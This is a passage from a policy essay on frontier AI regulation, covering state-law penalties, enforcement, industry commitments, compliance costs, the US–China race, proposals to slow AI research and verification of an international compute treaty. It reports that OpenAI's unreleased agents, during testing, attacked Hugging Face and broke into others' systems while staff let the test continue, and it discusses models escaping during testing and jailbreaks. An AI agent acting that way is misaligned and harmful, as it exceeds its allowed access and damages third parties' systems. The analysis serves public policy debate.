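The heaviest state duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million a year, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was earning more than $20 billion a year, or $1 million about every 26 minutes. The $3 million fine for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois equals less than an hour and a half of its revenue.

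The maximum European fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. California could impose several fines if a company broke several duties.

Small fines can be enough to enforce duties that cost little to meet. Writing a safety plan or filing an incident report may cost far less than a $1 million fine, and a company that refuses also risks bad publicity. The same fine would hardly matter to a company deciding whether to delay a release worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The state penalties are therefore better suited to making companies publish information than to making them give up a profitable model, and the state laws mostly require information.

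### Enforcement up to December 2026

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own safety plan required. OpenAI said the plan's wording was ambiguous and did not require those safeguards in this case. The group answered that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release, Fortune (2026) reports. The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it has brought no public case over the model.

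The Hugging Face attack led California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to open a formal investigation by September. At the end of that month he subpoenaed OpenAI for information (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November, seeking civil penalties and a court order to make it stop its unsafe testing. Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it released ChatGPT without knowing whether the product was safe.

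California brought its suit under unfair competition and public nuisance law, not SB 53, and the nuisance statute it cites dates from 1872. This is the largest case so far against a frontier developer over its testing, so its reliance on older law supports Chisholm's argument that governments should try existing law first. The drawback is that the state acted only after the agents had broken into other people's systems, and it complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A duty to report such incidents promptly would have given officials a right to some of the information they sought without a lawsuit.

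No regulator is known to have fined a frontier developer under any of the four laws. The record is short because two of the state laws have not taken effect and the EU has been able to fine these developers only since August.

### What have companies changed?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published safety plans in 2023 or 2024, before any of the state laws existed. It would be a mistake to credit the laws with these plans just because companies now publish them under a legal duty. A better test is whether a company did something new to meet a particular requirement:

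| What changed | When | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| First safety plans from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2023–2024 | The companies' own decisions |
| A separate Anthropic plan for complying with SB 53 | December 2025 | The law, which took effect days later |
| A "Frontier Governance Framework" designed to fit the three state laws | 2026 | The state laws |
| OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack | July 2026 | OpenAI's own decision, since SB 53 did not require it |
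| OpenAI's rewriting of its safety rules | August 2026 | The attack, perhaps with some pressure from the threat of enforcement |
| Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic | Autumn 2026 | A voluntary commitment |

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the Frontier Governance Framework as a sign that the industry may be moving towards the states' standard. The only changes that can be traced to the laws with much confidence are two documents, this framework and Anthropic's compliance plan. There is no public evidence yet that a state law has made a developer delay a model, strengthen a safeguard or spend more on protecting model weights.

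Some effects would be hard for outsiders to see. California does not publish companies' incident reports as they arrive, and its first yearly summary is not due until 2027. An engineer may also have won an argument for more testing by pointing to the law, without anyone outside the company hearing about it.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, helps explain why the visible changes are small. Its survey of legislation up to June 2026 found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law. A law that requires what leading companies already do will not change them much at first. It may still matter later, when one of them is short of money or behind a rival and wants to drop a precaution. It can also bring a less careful company up to the others' standard of disclosure.

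### Have voluntary promises worked?

Companies can take the same precautions without a law, and 16 of them made voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

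A company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing would also have scored zero, and it might have had security reasons for keeping quiet. So the scores don't prove that the companies broke their promises, but they show that the public usually could not tell whether a company had kept its promise to guard the weights. That promise is one of the most important for keeping models from criminals and hostile states.

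The newest set of promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the arrangement as "police yourselves". *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the signatories called the accord "morally binding" and left room for legislation later. Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026).

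The accord gained deadlines in December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies are to choose their auditors before they know the standards. Neither deadline had passed by early December, so it was too soon to judge whether the companies would comply.

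The accord's main advantage is speed. If the companies keep to the timetable, they will have auditors three months after signing, whereas the audit duty in Illinois begins in 2028. But a company can drop a voluntary audit when it becomes inconvenient, and the public may not find out what the company agreed to. In June the White House set up a confidential voluntary process for reviewing frontier models, and in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) a group of advocates asked the president to publish the terms of that process.

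Public promises can gain some legal force. Part of California's case is that OpenAI misled people by saying it tested models under strict control while failing to follow its own policies. If the court accepts this argument, companies will have more reason to keep the promises they publish, but also a reason to promise less.

### Is it only paperwork?

Critics of these laws suspect that companies will write plans, file reports and carry on as before. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, does not oppose regulation, but he says SB 53 requires a developer to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and follow it. A company that promises little can therefore comply easily. FAR.AI found that attackers could reliably jailbreak some leading models for under $300, while others withstood every attempt. Because SB 53 sets no minimum safety standard,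 the developers of both the weaker and the stronger models could be complying with it.

California and New York also lack a clear way to verify that a developer follows its plan, as Akerman points out. A whistleblower or a public accident may reveal a violation, but without either, a company could ignore parts of its plan for years. The research on crime suggests that a penalty deters much less when the offender doesn't expect to be caught.

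Loopholes can make a strict-sounding rule ineffective. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. A government could therefore weaken the requirement by understaffing CAISI, without repealing it.

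The best reply to the charge that the rules only produce paperwork is that a written plan makes later checks possible. An inspector can compare the tests a company ran with those it promised. An employee can point to a particular broken commitment, and a prosecutor can use it as evidence. Some of the paperwork that banks and airlines produce helps investigators find out what went wrong. But this defence works only if somebody eventually checks. Without audits or inspections, SB 53 obliges honest companies to describe their work, but dishonest companies have little to fear from it.

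Large companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. Barmann reports that OpenAI and Anthropic support a comprehensive AI bill that Congress has not passed. One federal law would be easier for them to follow than many state laws, and could be weaker. People also move between the companies and the organisations that advise governments. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined OpenAI, another has joined Anthropic, and a third has joined the California agency that receives incident reports.

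The $500 million revenue threshold is meant to keep the heaviest costs off small firms, but start-ups dispute that it does, according to Lawfare. For example, a large customer might demand the same safety documents from every supplier, even when the law doesn't require them. Still, the state laws as written put more duties on large developers than on small ones, the opposite of what one would expect from rules designed to keep newcomers out. If large firms have captured the process, the result is more likely to be weak rules than barriers to newcomers, and the failure of the stricter bills is consistent with that.

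### Could the companies leave?

Koonin likes the idea of supervising AI companies as examiners supervise banks, but warns that an AI company can move its research to another jurisdiction, while a bank can't easily leave the one where it does business. If strict rules drove the best developers abroad, the government would lose both the companies and its influence over them.

Developers cannot easily avoid these laws by moving, because the laws do not depend only on where a company has its headquarters. The EU's rules apply to any developer that puts a model on the European market. A Californian company that moved to Texas would still have to follow New York's law if it offered its models in New York. To escape American rules altogether, it would have to give up the American market or find a way to serve it from abroad. It would also need many advanced chips in its new country, and export controls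 could make those hard to get.

Koonin's point is stronger for research than for sales. Models that OpenAI had not released attacked Hugging Face. A company could do its riskiest training and testing in a country with few rules, then bring only the finished product to America or Europe. Rules that apply when a model is sold would come too late to prevent an escape during testing, although a government could still demand records of how the company had developed the model. No frontier developer is known to have left California because of SB 53, but that is weak evidence about the effect of stricter laws, since SB 53 gives companies little reason to leave.

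### Stronger proposals

Regulating the company instead of the model is one way to close the gap in the compute threshold. The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 paper on this approach suggests covering any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development, perhaps $1 billion a year. The rules could then govern how the company secures its weights, runs tests and uses models internally, whether or not a particular model took 10²⁶ operations to train. Such rules would have applied to OpenAI's experiments before any release. But a company that copies others' work cheaply might build a dangerous model while spending too little to be covered.

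Outside audits would address the lack of checking, provided that companies cannot pick a lenient auditor. Suppose that five auditors each have a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe company, independently of the others. If the company can try all five and publish only the best result, its chance of getting a pass is

*1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67*

or 67%. If a regulator assigns one auditor at random, the chance stays at 20%. Anthropic (2026) proposes outside evaluation in its *Advanced AI Framework*, and The Decoder reports that the plan includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, who could have no financial ties to the developer. Developers would also have to secure their weights, report serious security incidents within 15 days and publish a risk report at least every six months. The government could block risky models. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government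 assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier developers to assess.

Annual audits can miss what happens between them. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily, and a proposed law would station independent auditors inside the leading developers, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). This comes close to the bank supervision that Koonin favours. But after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found weaknesses at the bank without making it fix them quickly enough. OpenAI's staff likewise saw the alert on 27 June and let the test continue. An embedded evaluator would have helped only if they recognised the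 danger and had either the authority to stop the test or quick access to somebody with that authority.

Amodei's essay of November 2026 combines several of these ideas. He had already written in June that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough". He now proposes legislation based on five principles:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must test the models and have outsiders audit the results.
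3. Evaluators must work inside the companies.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people.
5. Governments and companies must control the pace of progress at the frontier.

Amodei heads Anthropic, which these laws would regulate. Anthropic already does some of what he proposes, so a legal duty to do it could cost the company less than it would cost competitors. A limit on the pace of progress could protect the leading company's position, but it would reduce Anthropic's revenue if Anthropic would otherwise have moved faster.

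The first three principles would mainly change how companies check their work, and the Hugging Face attack is good evidence that they need better checks. The last two would deliberately slow companies down. Amodei rejects a complete halt, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks an understanding with China on safety.

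## Would rules at home hand the lead to a rival state?

Laws that slow American developers might help Chinese developers, whom American law cannot slow. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes several blunter versions, from Washington, of Koonin's warning that limits would restrain the wrong side. Vice President Vance worried that pausing for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, warned that a country behind China on AI would be behind everywhere. The head of a technology trade group supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws, calling it "important in the race against China". The House passed the ban in 2025, but it never became law.

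These warnings justify dropping a rule only if it noticeably slows American developers, China's developers escape a similar delay, and losing the lead would do more damage than the rule prevents. Helen Toner had already called the fear overblown in a Foreign Affairs article, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises. Her main reason was that Chinese AI lagged behind and relied on American research. Chinese models have since come much closer, so that argument is now weaker.

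### What the present laws cost

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of complying with California's and New York's laws and a similar federal proposal. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous behaviour, have budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumed that a company paying higher salaries would spend $25 million on similar tests, which is at most 0.1% of the $25–75 billion he assumed it would cost to train GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay made the true figure about ten times higher, or 1%. Alexander allowed another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expected safety advocates to ask for next.

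The training cost is the least reliable of these numbers. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million hours on an H100 chip, which is $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour, and most recent Claude models took less. The $25 million for tests is 18% of the cost of one such run, but the final run is a small part of a developer's spending, which also includes experiments, failed runs and salaries. The tests would cost about 0.1% of OpenAI's yearly revenue, and 5% for a company just above the $500 million threshold in the state laws. Alexander's figure of 1–2% is therefore believable for the largest developers but probably too low for the smallest ones with the full set of duties.

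Europe's rules require more, but the leading developers already did much of the required work, so the rules add only the work they would otherwise have skipped.

The earlier estimate that efficiency improves sixfold a year makes it possible to turn these costs into time. If a rule raises the cost of a model by a fraction *x*, a developer with a fixed budget has to wait until efficiency has improved by the same fraction, which takes

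*t = ln(1 + x) ÷ ln 6 years*

A 1% increase costs two days and a 2% increase costs four. Even a 10% increase costs less than three weeks.

Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* argues that a company can't separate compliance from the rest of its work. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but the essay argues that it slows the business by far more than that. This is a fair criticism of any estimate based on budgets, but the essay doesn't measure the extra slowdown, and Facebook presumably keeps its lawyers because they also prevent expensive mistakes.

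Alexander accepts that he could be wrong by a factor of ten and that rules could pile up. Ten rules that each added 10% would multiply costs by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, and delay the developer by more than six months, which is most of the average American lead. The competitiveness argument works much better as a warning about rules piling up than as a reason to reject SB 53.

Skipping precautions also causes delays. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, lists failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release that delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A duty that prevented one such setback could save as much time as several years of paperwork takes. Security rules can also protect the lead directly, since a spy who copies a model's weights may erase it overnight. Suppose that a security rule causes a four-day delay and that a theft would erase a seven-month lead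 (about 210 days). The rule then preserves more of the lead than it uses up if it lowers the chance of theft by more than two percentage points.

Chip sales matter far more to the lead than any of these duties. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in which large exports of advanced chips would cut America's compute advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold. By the same arithmetic, that would shorten the lead by about 11 months. Alexander complains that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules have supported such exports.

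Rules on the use of AI could threaten the lead in a different way. Colorado's 2024 AI act, as passed, required schools, hospitals and businesses to assess their systems for discrimination every year and notify the people affected. Alexander thinks such duties could discourage thousands of small users from adopting AI, and adoption is where he expects China to compete hardest. Someone who worries mainly about China may therefore have more reason to oppose rules of this kind, which Koonin calls feasible, than to oppose the reporting duties on frontier developers.

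### Slowing down on purpose

A rule can also be designed to slow AI development. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much more capable model to help build later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and has delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) modelled how much each step would delay the full automation of AI research. The figures for the waiting periods assume that a wait applies to every improvement in the models.

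| Rule or step | Source of the estimate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Present state laws, adding 1% to costs | Arithmetic above | 2 days |
| The same with audits and chip location, adding 2% | Arithmetic above | 4 days |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Lifland | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Lifland | About 2 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Lifland | About 2 months |
| Ten rules that each add 10% to costs | Arithmetic above | About 6 months |

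The pretraining delay slows progress only a little because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the slowdown. With the longer waiting period, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive three and a half to five months later. All of Lifland's numbers are medians of very wide ranges.

Amodei's proposal would therefore cause a delay roughly 15 to 30 times as long as that from the duties Alexander assessed. It is also harder to bring about. Leicht and Singer (2026) note in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that developers would first have to agree on a suitable pace and how to check it, that antitrust law might obstruct an agreement, and that a single defector could leave the risk almost as high as before. They think the government would eventually have to write the agreement into law, and President Trump has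 shown no interest in that.

### China regulates its own developers

China already has binding rules on AI, some of them stricter than anything in the American state laws. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They require companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China to train on lawful data, act on illegal output and uphold "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the company must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to keep at least 2,000 test questions and for models to refuse at least 95% of those they should refuse. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

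The regulator enforces these rules mainly by controlling access to the market. It had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign, it reported action against more than 3,500 apps and other AI products. None of the three American state laws requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

Regulation can therefore delay a Chinese company's launch. But the 2023 measures exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they don't stop it from training a more powerful model. They also focus on political content, discrimination and privacy, and do little about what foreigners do with downloaded weights. Official guidance published in 2024 and updated in 2025 discusses loss of control and AI's help with biological and chemical weapons, but it isn't binding. Moonshot could still publish Kimi K3.1 Pro despite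 the model's hacking skills.

Regulation burdens closed societies too, but Chinese developers seem to escape duties aimed at catastrophic misuse. Those duties are also relatively light. Even if China matched none of them, the American disadvantage would be a matter of days, based on the calculation above.

### Does a lead last long enough to matter?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri of the Peking University School of Transnational Law calls the abandonment of safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that when each country drops its safeguards for fear of the other, both end up more exposed. In his view, the sacrifice makes sense only if a technological lead lasts, regulation slows innovation, and racing without safeguards improves national security, and he rejects all three claims.

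He points out that the American lead over Chinese models in performance fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A 2% gap in scores could still amount to several months. A short lead supports either side of the argument, because it is worth less than a long one but is easier to lose.

Abiri's case on innovation is weaker. He says companies find good rules helpful, and compares AI rules to the environmental standards that he credits with creating Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness, which is a more modest claim and safer to rely on. His argument about security bears most directly on misuse. A country that drops screening of DNA orders or testing of models also makes it easier for criminals and foreign agents to get dangerous help from its own companies.

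Arbel and Tokson dispute that AI development is a race. They see no finish line like the Moon landing, only a continuing contest in which each side's gains spread to the other. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Competitors could still see from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had its own version, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads have lasted for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. Those technologies depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, while AI methods spread through papers, products and staff who change jobs.

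They also think that talk of a race can create one, because each country treats the other's investment as a threat. Some Chinese developers reason this way. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Irene Zhang (2026) quotes the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, who expects AI to replace his speciality within a year or so. Liu keeps working on AI because other companies' models would advance without him, and he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI. He is one engineer writing a personal blog, but American developers give similar reasons.

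Arbel and Tokson still consider the lead worth having, as in any important industry, and want officials to weigh it against the benefits of regulation, as they would for medicines or chemicals.

### Why a few months might be decisive

People who think the lead is decisive can reasonably answer that AI may stop behaving like other industries once it can improve itself. Situational Awareness' *The free world must prevail* predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a military advantage perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines, as quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, as enough of an advantage "to achieve complete world domination".

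If the leader is seven months ahead and AI's research ability doubles every year, the leader's AI is 1.5 times as capable as its rival's. If self-improvement shortened the doubling time to one month, the same lead would make it 128 times as capable. A rule that delayed the leader by two months would reduce that to 32 times. Both doubling times are invented.

This reply has become stronger since Arbel and Tokson wrote in May 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models increasingly help to build their successors. Arbel and Tokson expected diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit this kind of self-improvement, and noted that in 2024 China added more generating capacity than the entire American grid. Shortages could still limit it, but self-improvement can no longer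 be treated as merely hypothetical.

The advantage would be decisive only if the leader could use it before the rival caught up. The rival is still seven months behind in both versions of the example, and will reach the same ability unless the leader stops it. Arbel and Tokson think stopping it would take conquest, sabotage or a believable threat of destruction, all against a country with nuclear weapons that are hard to disable through computer networks. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thinks China might attack Taiwan or American AI projects first if it expected to fall permanently behind. He also asks what the lead is in, since one country could have the best model while the other has more robots, drones and factories. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, worries about another kind of lead. He thinks developing countries are coming to depend on Chinese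 open-weight models, and that Amodei's plan would discourage American ones.

A defensive version of the argument is more convincing. A country can suffer from being several months behind an enemy's cyberweapons even if world domination is not at stake. A larger lead can also make it easier for developers to be cautious, because those in a close race have more reason to skip tests. Situational Awareness makes this point, and Anthropic thinks a longer lead would help American efforts to work with Chinese experts on safety.

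### The lead as a limit on slowing down

Amodei wants democracies to slow down, but only by an amount "limited by the lead" that their companies hold over authoritarian states, according to Shultz's *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026). If they slow down more than that, Amodei expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead, ignore the risks that American companies are trying to control, and perhaps gain military dominance. Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that Chinese developers are unconcerned about losing control of AI.

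In the simplest case, every month of slowing uses up a month of lead. But Chinese developers learn from American models, so slower American progress may also slow them. The essay *America First* suggests this while calling it speculation. Let *L* be the present lead, *d* the delay at home and *c* the share of that delay that passes on to the rival. The remaining lead is

*L − (1 − c) × d*

and it reaches zero when *d = L ÷ (1 − c)*. The table gives this limit for three leads and three invented values of *c*.

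| Lead at the start | No delay passes on | A quarter passes on | Half passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release) | 2.1 months | 2.8 months | 4.2 months |
| 7 months (Epoch AI's average) | 7 months | 9.3 months | 14 months |
| 24 months (the most Anthropic hopes for by 2028) | 24 months | 32 months | 48 months |

Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts America's lead at six to nine months, which supports the middle row. With a seven-month lead, America would lose about two months to the 60–90-day waiting period and stay five months ahead. With a two-month lead, it would lose nearly all of its advantage. Amodei's limit therefore permits his waiting period on most estimates of the lead, but not on the smallest.

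Amodei writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, but no common estimate of America's present lead is that long. Under his own rule, America would have to extend its lead or persuade China to slow down too to gain that time. This explains why he supports both tighter export controls and talks with Beijing. Lifland thinks even two years would be too short. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China. He would resume research only if the talks fail, and then as slowly as America can without losing.

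Parrack argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much compute, which a lead measured in months doesn't capture. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The American developer could cut its research compute to 29% (1 ÷ 3.5) of its current level and still keep pace. If that's right, America could slow down for years without falling behind, and use the spare chips for safety work, defence and serving customers.

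The record gives some reason to doubt Parrack's conclusion. A country doing research nearly twice as fast should be extending its lead, but none of the measures shows the gap growing. If Chinese developers have kept up by copying American models, slowing those models would slow China too, and Parrack's conclusion still holds. If they have kept up through better methods of their own, an American developer that cut its research to their level of compute would probably lose its lead. If China pooled its compute, a case Parrack also considers, three Chinese developers of equal size would together have 86% as much as the American one, leaving it little room to cut back.

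For misuse by criminals, the drawback of slowing only American developers is that defenders can get less warning before a Chinese model with some dangerous ability becomes downloadable, even though that model arrives no sooner. Mythos 5 gave defenders about five months' notice of what Kimi K3.1 Pro would be able to do. If Anthropic had reached that ability two months later and Moonshot had kept to its schedule, defenders would have had about three months. Amodei's waiting period avoids part of this problem because it restricts the use of a new model for AI research but lets the developer give the model to defenders at once.

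## Could a treaty bind a state that wants to cheat?

American law can't make a Chinese laboratory test its models or slow down. Koonin infers that nobody can control AI development as a whole, and that governments should therefore aim for transparency at home and better defences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes from the same fact that the law must cover the whole world. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he argues that states should halt the most advanced AI development everywhere and be ready to use force to uphold the ban.

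### Why Yudkowsky wants a worldwide law

Yudkowsky believes nobody knows how to control a machine far more intelligent than people, and that the first attempt could kill everyone. If so, a data centre in Iceland is as dangerous to Americans as one in Texas. Stopping one company achieves little, because others will buy the chips it would have used and hire its researchers. Shutting down 5% of AI research would delay everyone's death slightly, not save 5% of people. He rejects private violence against AI companies partly for this reason.

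He wants governments to gather the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If a country built an unsupervised data centre and diplomacy failed, he would have other countries destroy it with conventional weapons. He would apply this even to North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. He also wants states to state this threat plainly in advance, because he thinks Hitler misread Britain's polite warnings in 1939.

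The argument is much stronger for some dangers than for others. Reducing fraud doesn't require a worldwide law, because a rule that covers half the world's AI companies could still prevent a good deal of it. An engineered pandemic is closer to Yudkowsky's case, because one careless country could endanger all the others. A government's willingness to go to war also depends on how likely it thinks the disaster is. Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, but a government that put the chance at one in a million would be very unlikely to bomb North Korea to prevent it.

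### The draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a complete treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The ceiling is a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, and DeepSeek's R1, trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would have exceeded it. People could keep using existing models.

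The treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored building. It would also ban research into better training methods, since these could make smaller runs dangerous.

A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. Other members could then demand an inspection and impose sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb the site. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or destroy its large groups of chips.

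Scher and colleagues admit the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, end the American lead and give governments powers they could abuse. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist.

The threat of force is more believable against a small country than against the treaty's two leaders, the United States and China, which both have large nuclear arsenals. If China cheated, the United States would more likely resume its own development or try to sabotage China's than attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the great powers already deter each other because each could hack, sabotage or attack a rival project that threatened to give its owner a monopoly. A treaty might therefore rely on threats that exist without it, but a state can respond only to cheating it knows about.

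### Is there nothing to inspect?

Koonin thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because AI has no equivalent of the physical plants and materials needed to make a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can work because, with nuclear weapons, "there is something for inspectors to inspect".

A state would struggle to hide the largest AI projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) reports that a hundred thousand H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and removing their heat takes a large cooling plant. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can detect sites down to about 10,000 H100s, or 10 megawatts. A site that size needs cooling towers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. One program that searches satellite images recognised every data centre above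 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

The table combines these estimates with Scher and colleagues' figures for how long a site of each size would take to reach the treaty's limit. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take a hundred times as long.

| H100s at the site | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
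| 100,000 | 130 MW | 3 hours | 12 days | Power lines, heat and a large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 10–13 MW | 28 hours | 4 months | Cooling towers on a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 3 years | Little, since hospitals and hotels have similar cooling |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | 32 years | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | 26 kW | 2 years | 200 years | A steady load equal to about 20 homes |

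A site too small for satellites to recognise would therefore take years to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, but it could pass the treaty's lower limit in days or weeks. Inspectors have a reasonable chance of catching the larger training run before it finishes. The lower limit leaves a wider safety margin but is much harder to enforce.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, and 100,000 would be enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in under two weeks. They also use production figures to calculate a rough ceiling on the number of hidden chips. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, researchers have traced 15.7 million to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. An obvious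 place to start would be the smuggled chips in China, which Epoch AI puts at 290,000 or more.

A million H100s in one place would draw about 1.3 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces, so a cheating state would have to spread them out or bury them. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, which gives spies and whistleblowers more time to discover it. Power use is a less reliable clue. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state might supply a hidden site without using the public grid. The amount of work chips do per watt also rises about 1.6-fold each year. If that continues, a site of a given computing power would need only a tenth as much electricity after five years.

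### Splitting the work among small sites

A state can also cheat by splitting one training run across many buildings. Each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites periodically exchange improvements over an ordinary internet connection. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, asks how well electricity records would expose such a network in the United States.

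A 16-chip site with its own meter is fairly easy to find because it draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, while most businesses use far less power after closing. Canadian experience suggests that utilities can find loads of this size. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at about 4,000 sites, each using roughly 20 to 40 kilowatts by Parshall's estimate. The utility compared the power it sent down each line with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by over 80%.

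A careful cheat would instead hide the chips behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the chips, which leaves about 235,000 possible sites. Inspectors would have to visit some of these at random. If they visit a fraction *f* of the buildings and the cheat uses *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one hidden site is

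*1 − (1 − f)ᵏ*

A cheating state that uses more sites can make each one smaller, but it also gives inspectors more chances to find one. Parshall calculated how many visits a year would give a 95% chance of finding one site within two years. He chose two years because better chips and methods would probably overtake any training run that lasted longer.

| Size of the hidden run | 16-chip sites needed | Visits a year | Visits a year if the cheat chooses the best size of site and host |
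|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 13 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
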